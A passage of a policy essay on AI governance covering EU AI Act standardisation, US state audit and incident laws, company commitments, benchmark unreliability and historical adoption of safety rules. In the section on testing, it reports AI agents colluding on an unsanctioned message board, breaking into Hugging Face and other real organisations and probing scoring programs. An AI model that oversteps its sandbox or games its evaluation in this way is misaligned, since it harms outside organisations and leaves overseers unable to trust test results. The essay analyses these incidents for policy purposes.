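4. The Commission compares the finished standard with the law. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

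Only the last step gives the standard legal effect. From then on, regulators treat a company that follows the standard as complying with the duties it covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". The European Parliament and member states can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

The committee for AI is JTC 21, which two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. Seven Commission officials are observers who explain the law to the experts but do not draft or vote. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who the expert works for. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that, in a questionnaire launched in March 2025, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and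 independents made up more than half of the experts.

That figure does not refute the complaint. "Independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and a head count does not show who writes the text. A large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years. The four groups that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment share about €4.2 million a year in EU grants, which has to cover their work on every kind of standard. They still have some influence. The consumer group has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and the small-business group leads the one responsible for risk management and quality management. Industry also has good reasons to take part, since companies know how the systems work and will have to apply the standards.

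Publishing each expert's employer would let outsiders test the claim of capture. Even the drafts have been hard to follow. A contributor to the AI Standards Hub recalls that getting a clear picture used to require insider access to committee meetings. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

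### How a voluntary text gains force

A company can ignore a European standard, but must then prove by other means that it complies with the law, which is slower and less certain. American laws are less closely tied to standards. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that preceded the signed law requires large developers to publish how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer that uses very few of these could apparently comply by explaining why.

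Standards can also gain force without legislation. A hospital or ministry can require its AI suppliers to be certified. An insurer can charge a company more, or refuse to cover it, for not following a standard that the insurer thinks reduces claims. A court deciding whether a company was negligent can compare its conduct with a recognised standard.

Insurance, liability and purchasing rules work best for ordinary harms. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. The losses could also exceed what the insurer or the developer could pay. Liability is also limited by what the developer can pay, and it depends on victims being able to show who caused the harm. Purchasing rules do not apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own research. Standards therefore need the support of law more for the most extreme risks than for harms such as those from a faulty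 hiring tool.

### Five years for the first standard

JTC 21's first standard for the AI Act took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was five years and four months after the committee began work, and more than three years after the Commission first formally requested AI standards. A Substack post by adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the subject's complexity, the need for agreement within an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements in the Act that no international standard covered.

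Adopting an existing standard would have been quicker, but the Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, differed too much from the Act in its idea of risk and its overall purpose. The Act is meant to prevent harm to other people, which an organisation can cause even while managing the risks to its own objectives very well. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts and found further problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

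CEN and CENELEC then shortened the procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft went well, there would be no formal vote, and any comments would wait for the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the change could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

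The first standard to appear, EN 18286, concerns quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider that follows it will have a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act. The Commission's request for standards covers eight articles, including those on accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity, so most of them still depend on the other standards.

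### A law that waited for its standards

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, less than a month after CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286. Legislators postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported the new dates, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Reset* confirmed them.

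The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites the late standards and member states' delays in setting up the authorities and assessment procedures that companies would need. Together, these delays had made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected.

Late standards did not make postponement unavoidable. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage. The amendment was also part of a wider effort to simplify EU rules, so some legislators may have welcomed a reason to delay. Even so, the episode shows that when a law depends on a standard, anyone who delays the standard also weakens the argument for applying the law on time. A ranking of projects could easily miss this drawback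 of relying on standards.

### A code of practice as a substitute

The Commission's request to JTC 21 covers high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models that frontier developers train. For those models, the EU used a code of practice. Independent experts began drafting it in September 2024 and finished in July 2025, about two months late but far quicker than JTC 21. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies to the most capable models. The Commission has endorsed the code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

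The drafting was faster partly because the experts could consult widely and then settle the text without waiting for national bodies to approve it. However, the code has less legal weight. A signatory can use it to show compliance with the AI Act, but only a harmonised standard, one the Commission has requested and accepted, brings the presumption of conformity described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

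The code also lets each developer decide the hardest question, which is how much risk to accept. This made it easier to sign but harder to enforce. The Commission has since used the same approach for a code on labelling AI-generated content. Independent experts drafted that code too, with contributions from hundreds of interested parties, according to insider.gr's *Κομισιόν*.

The Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is little time to investigate a company and reach a decision, so the code's effect on conduct is still largely untested.

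### Audits and incident reports in American states

Illinois has gone furthest on audits. A law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary. The state can charge developers fees to recover its costs, which partly addresses the shortage of resources that often weakens enforcement.

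To keep auditors independent, the version of the bill that preceded the signed law would also bar the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents, although the developer could restrict copying and note-taking. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer would also send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. That would give officials some information about automated AI research before its results reach the public.

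An audit that finds full compliance does not show that a model is safe, because the developer writes its own safety plan and chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company that faithfully follows a weak plan should pass. The penalties are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. Bad publicity from a critical audit may worry such a company more than the fine.

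California has concentrated on who may assess AI systems. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organisations" and sets requirements for their expertise, methods and independence, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405, which the governor signed the same day, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and one for emerging best practice, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The signed version puts an existing state agency in charge, with working groups to help identify standards.

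The states also set different deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours, and California gives them 15 days. A shorter deadline helps only if the definition covers the right events. In the earlier Illinois text, a loss of control or the theft of model weights counts if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but not during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 injured nobody and began in a test, so a lawyer could argue that even this bill would not have required a report.

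The main rules have different starting dates, and most have yet to produce any results:

| Rule | Starts | First evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Requests for information, then decisions |
| New York incident reports | 1 January 2027; registration began in November 2026 | Reports during 2027 |
| California SB 813 | 1 January 2027 | Criteria for assessors, then voluntary assessments |
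| EU high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Inspections by national authorities |
| Illinois audits | 1 January 2028 | Redacted audit reports in 2028 or early 2029 |

### What companies promised and what they did

Voluntary commitments have a longer record, because the White House obtained a set of them from leading AI companies in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these promises. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The scores count only what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero, though a promise that outsiders cannot check is of little use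 to them anyway.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well developers manage risk, regardless of what they have promised. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic came first with 35% and OpenAI second with 33%. OpenAI's rating is compatible with its 83% score for keeping promises, because a company can keep most of its promises and still manage risk poorly if those promises were modest.

Companies can also change a promise when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change reflects the familiar pressure not to slow down alone, but a pledge with this exception doesn't apply in a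 close race, which is when people wanted it to apply. Because the policy was public, outsiders could at least see what had changed.

Newer commitments allow more outside checking. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which also covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that no court can enforce the accord.

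Evaluators embedded in a company could learn much more than someone who tests a finished model for a week, but how much they can tell the public will depend on their contracts. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish, or who can be dismissed without a reason, has little power to expose a problem. Researchers could draft standard contract terms covering access, payment, dismissal and the right to warn a regulator, and later studies could score companies' contracts against them.

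### Standards need reliable tests

The Commission assesses European standards against a checklist that requires, among other things, clear wording and reproducible tests that can demonstrate compliance objectively. These criteria would be hard to meet in a standard for dangerous capabilities in frontier models, because the tests for those capabilities are unreliable.

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of what AI agents can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the current task set has too few tasks that long. In March 2026 METR also corrected its statistical method, which lowered some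 recent models' results by up to 20%. If a law imposed extra safeguards on models with a time horizon above 15 hours, a 20% correction would exempt a model first measured at 17 hours by lowering its result to 13.6, even though the model itself had not changed.

Faulty questions cause a different kind of error. OpenAI examined 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole test is lower. But those roughly 82 problems make up about 16% of the full set of 500, so a model that solved everything correctly could score as low as about 84%. Some models had also seen problems from the test during training, which would raise their scores. The two errors do not reliably cancel out, and a regulator could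 not tell the size of either from a single percentage. Epoch AI also corrected its FrontierMath test in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems.

Testing AI agents for hacking skills can itself cause harm. In the attack of 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

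Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. It also reported that a malicious software package made by one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident in September.

These incidents also made it harder to measure what models can do. A score is a poor measure of a model's skill at the intended task if its agents have been attacking the scoring system. Anthropic then halted external tests of its models' hacking skills, so for a time outsiders could learn less about those skills. By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute studied the same kind of behaviour without endangering anyone, by running an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a complete simulation with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched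 off. The Next Web reported that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Research projects that follow from these failures

A specification for secure test facilities would address the most serious problem. It could cover network isolation, limits on communication between agents, the handling of software downloads, independent logging and a way to shut everything down quickly. As a small first step, an outside team could try to break out of one existing test environment, starting with the routes that models used in 2026, and publish the findings that are safe to share. Access is a bigger obstacle than knowledge, because developers may not want outsiders to examine the systems that hold their most capable models.

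Another project is a common format for reporting test results. The earlier Illinois text requires machine-readable risk summaries but does not specify which fields they should contain. A useful template would record the model version, the tools it could use, whether its safeguards were on, the number of attempts, the version of the test and any known faulty questions, and would give a range instead of a single score. This would make a bad test's faults easier to find, though it would not fix them. GovAI's STREAM proposal already does some of this for chemical and biological tests, so researchers could extend it to hacking and automated AI research with fairly little extra work.

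Auditors need a method as well as a template. The Illinois law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial accounting with no settled equivalent for AI safety. If a formal standard took as long as the EU's first one, it would arrive in 2032, four years after the audits begin. Auditors will therefore have to improvise, and a good draft procedure published in 2027 could become the default. Researchers could test a draft with a volunteer developer before the legal deadline.

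An exam could also test whether auditors are competent. An examiner could prepare the records of an invented AI company, plant 20 serious faults in them, and count how many a candidate finds. If the pass mark is 14 and the chance of finding each fault is independent, an auditor who typically finds 80% of faults would pass about 91% of the time, while one who finds half would pass about 6% of the time. Real audits are harder, because companies may hide faults and nobody knows how many there are. But such an exam would help California's agency more than a list of degrees and years of experience, and universities could build one without access to a frontier model.

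### Are standards the tractable choice?

Standards look attractive in the expected-value formula because they are likely to be adopted. California, New York and Illinois have passed broadly similar laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together these amount to a national compliance standard in practice, since developers operate in all three states. Technical monitoring of chips has no comparable legal backing. But expected value also depends on how much harm a standard prevents, and the features that make a standard easy to adopt can reduce that amount.

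Standards often regulate procedure. Companies can agree to keep records more easily than they can agree on how dangerous a model may be. Procedural standards also last longer. JTC 21 began work 17 months before ChatGPT appeared. A rule about documenting decisions can still apply after such a change, but a test designed for the models of 2021 would be useless now. The drawback is that the most durable standards tend to provide the least information about what a model can do.

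Industry capture could further weaken both standards and voluntary commitments. The companies that must follow a standard have the most expertise and the strongest reason to attend the meetings where it is drafted, and they benefit if it describes what they already do. The evidence of capture at JTC 21 is inconclusive because nobody has published a list of the experts' employers. Voluntary commitments are a clearer case, since a developer that writes its own safety policy can also change it.

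The best defence of a weak standard is that it creates institutions that governments can later strengthen. Even a limited annual audit requires trained auditors, a state office that receives their reports and company staff who prepare for it. Raising the requirements later is easier than starting from nothing. American state laws give this view some support. California's law came first, New York's followed with a shorter reporting deadline, and Illinois's then added compulsory audits, all within about a year. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC have promised to start work on the next version of each fast-tracked standard as soon as it is published.

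Rules can also become weaker, as the EU's postponement and Anthropic's abandoned pledge show. An invented example shows how much a weak standard's value can depend on whether it is later tightened. Suppose a weak standard removes 0.02 percentage points of catastrophic risk and a strong one removes 0.2. If a weak standard has a 25% chance of becoming a strong one, its expected benefit is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.065 points, more than three-quarters of which comes from the chance of tightening. Holding out for a strong standard would be better only if it had more than about a one-in-three chance of success. Someone who thinks weak rules make legislators complacent could reasonably believe the chance is that high.

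Supporters of weak standards therefore have reason to build in ways to tighten them, such as expiry dates, compulsory reviews and published audit findings that legislators can use. The earlier Illinois text, for example, requires the state to report every year from 2029 and allows it to recommend changes to the law. To guard against weaker federal rules, the text lets developers follow a federal law instead only if its requirements, including independent audits, are substantially equivalent or stricter. That clause would not help if Congress overrode state AI laws altogether. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes such laws, so Congress may decide whether Illinois can tighten its own.

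## Historical and political evidence on which recommendations get adopted

Whether Illinois can tighten its audits depends partly on the federal government, and most of the projects in the published agendas also depend on politicians. The chance of adoption is the term in the expected-value formula that AI researchers know least about. Past attempts to control dangerous technology give some idea of how long adoption takes, and political scientists have measured how much advocates and researchers can influence it.

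### Nuclear inspection

In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for a bomb. The committee thought inspection alone would fail, because a country could divert material from a plant it ran itself. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. His version added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working.

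The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, starting with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Each side had asked the other to take the larger risk first. An AI treaty would raise the same difficulty if China had to open its data centres before the United States gave up any of its lead.

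Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this episode for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical schemes for control can win broad support when people face a very dangerous technology, though that support can be weak or cynical. They also thought that secrecy did harm and that technical experts needed political skill to have any effect.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks like a quicker success. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953 and it came into being in July 1957, so people who want a similar agency for AI like to point out that it took less than four years. But the powers that make it an attractive model came much later:

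| Step | Date | Years after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The agency begins work | 1957 | 4 |
| It adopts its first general rules for inspections | 1961 | 7 |
| A treaty obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material | 1970 | 16 |
| The agency approves a model agreement for finding undeclared activity | 1997 | 43 |

Governments could agree on the early agency quickly because it required little of them and offered help with nuclear power. The last step came after inspectors learned in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the agency was checking the material Iraq had declared. A system that checked only declared AI chips would have the same weakness.

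Intrusive inspection is hard to agree on even when both sides want a deal. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that it makes a country easier to attack, and that often no arrangement does both. The test ban talks of 1963 fit this account. American negotiators wanted about seven inspections a year of suspicious tremors on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three at most. The resulting treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside, but still allowed underground tests.

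The United States had been paying for research on detecting nuclear tests since 1959, under a programme called Vela. In 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Tom Milton, who runs a British company that builds tools for verifying chip use, compares the billions of dollars spent on Vela with the roughly 50 engineers he believes work on compute verification worldwide. Someone has to design the verification equipment, let both sides attack it, manufacture it and persuade them to trust it. Milton says that if the United States and China agreed next month to pause training, they could verify the pause only by shutting data centres down entirely. He has a commercial interest in more funding for this work, but the test ban supports him on one point, because its negotiators could use only methods that already existed.

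### Two safety rules that followed accidents

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, and ordinary industries may be a better guide to standards and audits. Aviation regulators now require airliners to carry a device that warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them whether to climb or descend. Engineers began serious work on the idea after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people. Congress created a new aviation agency within about two years, but the agency did not settle on a design until 1981. Congress made the device compulsory in 1987, the year after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people. After an extension, airlines had until the end of 1993 to fit it, 37 years after the Grand Canyon collision.

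Food safety followed a similar course. From 1959, the food company Pillsbury worked with NASA and the US Army to keep astronauts' food free of contamination. They identified each production step where something could go wrong, set limits for it and kept records. Pillsbury presented the method publicly in 1971, and in 1985 a National Academy of Sciences committee recommended that regulators adopt it. Little changed for meat until 1993, when undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box made more than 700 people ill and killed four children. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued a rule requiring the method in large meat plants from 1998 and in the smallest from 2000.

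In both cases, researchers had most of the design ready before the accident that persuaded politicians to act, so legislators could demand something specific instead of another study. Even so, most companies did not have to comply until five to seven years after the accident. If AI rules took that long after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, they would bind developers between 2031 and 2033, later than several forecasts for very advanced AI.

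These cases probably make adoption look more likely than it is, because people remember the proposals that succeeded. A safety method leaves few traces if no disaster like the Cerritos collision prompts its adoption. Some disasters also change little. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. Congress made it free to freeze a credit file the next year, but over the following seven years it passed no general law on data security. The time adoption takes also depends on the starting date chosen, since the meat rule took either 27 years or five to reach large plants. These histories can therefore show how a recommendation gets adopted, but we can't use them to estimate how likely adoption is.

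### Is political will the bottleneck?

Both safety methods were adopted only once politicians cared. The essay that reported the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders claims that AI governance is in the same position, with more good ideas than anyone will use. Its author recommends moving people from research into advocacy, meaning regular contact with ministers, legislators and journalists to convince them that the danger is real. The author, who runs a think tank that does this work, advises readers to discount the argument accordingly.

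By mid-2026 about 40 members of Congress, or 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over AI. That was up from a handful in early 2023, and the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months. If the doubling continued, more than half of Congress would have spoken about the subject by late 2027. By one count, though, only about three members have introduced serious legislation. A single remark is enough to include a member in the total, which can fall only when members leave, so it is a better measure of how familiar the subject has become than of how members will vote.

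The author also reports from experience that at least a third of the policymakers they met at international forums had never had a real conversation about catastrophic risk. The 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI suggest that campaigners rarely start such conversations. About 7% raised loss of control, and fewer than 1% discussed human extinction or anything similar.

Some safety practices go unenforced. US law still does not require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, although the measure has wide support and the White House's AI plan mentioned it. Anthropic received SaferAI's highest rating, 35%, but a company that adopted every good practice found at any of its rivals would score 59%. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the problem if companies were willing to adopt them.

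The 59% figure can also support the other side. It shows that companies could do much better without any new ideas, but also that a developer that copied everything the industry already does would still fall far short of full marks. A commenter on the essay pointed out that Shlegeris's remark may apply only to AI near the human level, not to superintelligence. The author accepts that current methods may not be enough, but replies that using them is the way to find out. Incident reports, for example, would show where the methods fail.

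#### What coordination might be worth

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, has tried to estimate how much political will could reduce the risk of AI taking control. He describes several levels of effort. In Plan D, which is close to the present situation, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. In Plan A, governments make and enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI development. He first estimated the risk at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. He has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, and he stresses that the result depends on how well governments carry out the plan. He thinks a nearly ideal version would leave roughly half that risk.

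The revision lowers the benefit from 38 percentage points to 26. Under the formula, a campaign that raised the chance of Plan A by one percentage point would reduce risk by 0.26 percentage points instead of 0.38. That is still far more than either invented project in the worked example achieved, but the comparison is unfair because Greenblatt's figures are tentative and the campaign's effect on the plan's chances is a further guess. He also helped to write the AI Futures Project's plan. One careful forecaster changed his estimate this much in a few months, which shows how imprecisely anyone can know these numbers.

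#### How many advocates are enough?

The claim that research crowds out advocacy relies on a count from 2025. The director of the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, searched organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance in the United States and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. Many researchers also brief officials, but even after making a generous allowance for this, he found nearly three researchers per advocate. His organisation had recently failed to win money from most of the field's main funders. He did not publish the underlying list but offered to show it to people with a good reason to check it.

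The essay on political will argues that support workers are only as useful as the team they support. A surveyor can help a thousand builders use a site well, but a crew of two needs both people to build. If advocates are the ones who change laws, three researchers behind each advocate is too many. The essay favors equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher. On these figures, equal numbers would mean moving about 73 people from research to advocacy.

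The analogy is only partly right. An hour of a surveyor's work serves one site, whereas any number of advocates can use the same report, and researchers may have to examine ten proposals to find one that deserves a campaign. The ratio therefore cannot show which activity is short of people. It would be more useful to know whether finished proposals lack a sponsor, which varies by subject. DNA screening needs a legislature to act, while compute verification still needs engineering work, since nobody has tested it across a working data centre. The essay's author says that basic verification is already good enough to begin with, but Milton, who builds the tools, says that the only complete option today is to switch the chips off.

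#### When advocacy backfires

Some critics think more advocacy could do harm. Dean Ball, the main writer of the White House's AI plan, takes superintelligence seriously but expects early laws to lock in the wrong approach, and he distrusts the government that would apply them. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, warns that alarm without concrete proposals can push people into racing to build AI, as when fear of dangerous AI helped inspire new AI companies. Campaigns can also make a technical subject partisan, and a research group known for campaigning may stop being invited to technical meetings.

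The essay answers that AI is already a partisan subject, that advocates now have specific requests to make, and that clumsy rules matter little compared with a roughly even chance of an AI takeover. The last reply works against worries about cost or lost innovation, but it is much weaker against the worry that a campaign might speed up the AI race, because high stakes multiply the harm from a backfire as much as the benefit from success. Ngo's objection suggests that researchers could reduce that danger by finishing a proposal before anyone campaigns for it.

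### What political scientists have measured

Some studies of lobbying include the failures, unlike the chosen histories. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues sampled 98 issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington and followed them for four years (*Lobbying and Policy Change*, 2009). Policy did not change at all on about six in ten. Defending existing policy gave a side a strong advantage, while spending more money gave only a weak one. When policy did change, it often changed substantially. This base rate is discouraging for AI governance, because all 98 issues already had professional lobbyists and many ideas on the research agendas have none.

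Individual conversations also move opinion less than campaigners hope. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla have studied deep canvassing, in which a volunteer spends about ten minutes at someone's door, listens without judging and exchanges personal stories. In experiments published in 2020 on attitudes to immigrants and transgender people, these conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. The effect lasted for months, which is unusual. Broockman and Kalla also combined 49 field experiments on ordinary campaign contact in American general elections, and their best estimate of its effect on people's choice of candidate was zero.

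Unlike voters canvassed at home, officials have to take a position on AI anyway, and they may know little about it. Experiments on lobbying legislators have had mixed results. Daniel Bergan (2009) found that an email campaign substantially raised support for a smoking ban in New Hampshire's legislature, but four later experiments in two other state legislatures, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, found that direct lobbying had no effect on legislators' positions. Access is easier to measure than persuasion. In another experiment by Kalla and Broockman, senior congressional officials were three to four times as likely to attend a meeting when the organisers revealed that the guests were donors.

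This evidence supports the essay's advice to repeat a message through several independent people, since one meeting probably achieves almost nothing. It also counts against judging advocacy by the number of meetings held.

#### When research changed a decision

Research can change policy without a campaign if it answers a question that officials already have. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort et al., 2021) describes a test of this in Brazil, in which randomly chosen mayors were told about studies showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. This is the clearest evidence in this section that research findings can change what governments do, but the letters were cheap and uncontroversial, and they brought in money.

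Most AI rules have none of those advantages, and even easy measures often fail to spread. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos studied 30 American cities that had run 73 trials of small changes to their communications, such as rewording a letter. The cities adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. They adopted about two-thirds of the changes to letters they were already sending, but only about one in eight of those that required a new letter. This favours adding a question to a form that AI developers already file over creating a new reporting system.

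California's SB 53 is a closer precedent. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The sponsor of SB 53 then rewrote the bill to follow the report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The recommendations had an unusually good chance of being adopted because the person who could block the law had asked for them. The report also supported outside checks on developers, but the sponsor dropped a requirement for independent audits before the final vote.

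The same pattern appears in the Nunn-Lugar programme, where a researcher who wrote a report on Soviet warheads stayed to help draft the law. Neither case can show what would have happened without the research. But both suggest that when two questions are equally good, a researcher should choose the one that a particular official needs answered by a particular date.

### The opening after the November elections

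The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) cites an estimate of about 255 Democratic House seats, while WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) gives 256, with 55 in the Senate. On WilmerHale's figures, a bill with every Democrat's vote would need five Republican senators to get past a filibuster. To override a veto, the same bill would need 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives.

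Democrats have promised many AI bills (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a ban on superintelligence, and Representative Yvette Clarke wants rules on how AI companies use personal data (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026). Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (HeadTopics, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Sanders told McQue that Trump might still be persuaded on AI safety because he often changes his mind. Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the veto as a reason for Congress to write lighter rules (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026).

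Voters' concern about AI is hard to interpret. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing. People tend to express more concern about AI when asked about it directly than when they have to name the country's problems themselves, and a voter angry about electricity prices may have no view on automated research. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres. That is more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. No bill on catastrophic risk has yet had comparable support, so concern about AI may produce laws on energy sooner than on safety.

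#### The 80,000 Hours plan

Wiblin's plan for the new Congress, published by 80,000 Hours, includes two routes that don't need the president's signature. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees whose views on AI it rejects, and committees can make company staff answer questions under oath. He would ask how much compute the largest training runs are using, what evidence Anthropic has that it can safely let AI improve itself, and which safety tests gave results too embarrassing to publish. Hearings could supply some of the information about automated research that the published agendas call for, though they cannot set rules, and a simple majority can start them in January. A researcher's precise questions for a committee would have a much better chance of adoption than a proposal for a new regulatory agency.

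In legislation, he looks first to measures that both parties like, such as making companies protect their model weights from theft. He also sees some signs of broad support for whistleblower protection, incident reports to Congress and "kill switches" for shutting AI systems down. He would fund the government's AI testing agency through a bill that has to pass. That agency, which Fist and colleagues called CAISI, is now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

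Wiblin does not expect these measures to be enough. He thinks that slowing AI development would take another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack, and that people should write the laws for that moment now. Willingness to act might then be 10 or 100 times greater, but many of the legislators involved would know little about AI and would need a simple message. He expects the message to be "ban superintelligence". The proposals he wants to have ready, as 80,000 Hours lists them, would give that slogan workable content:

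- Developers would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on serving customers, and a regulator could raise or lower the share.
- Companies could use a model internally only if it finished training at least six months earlier.
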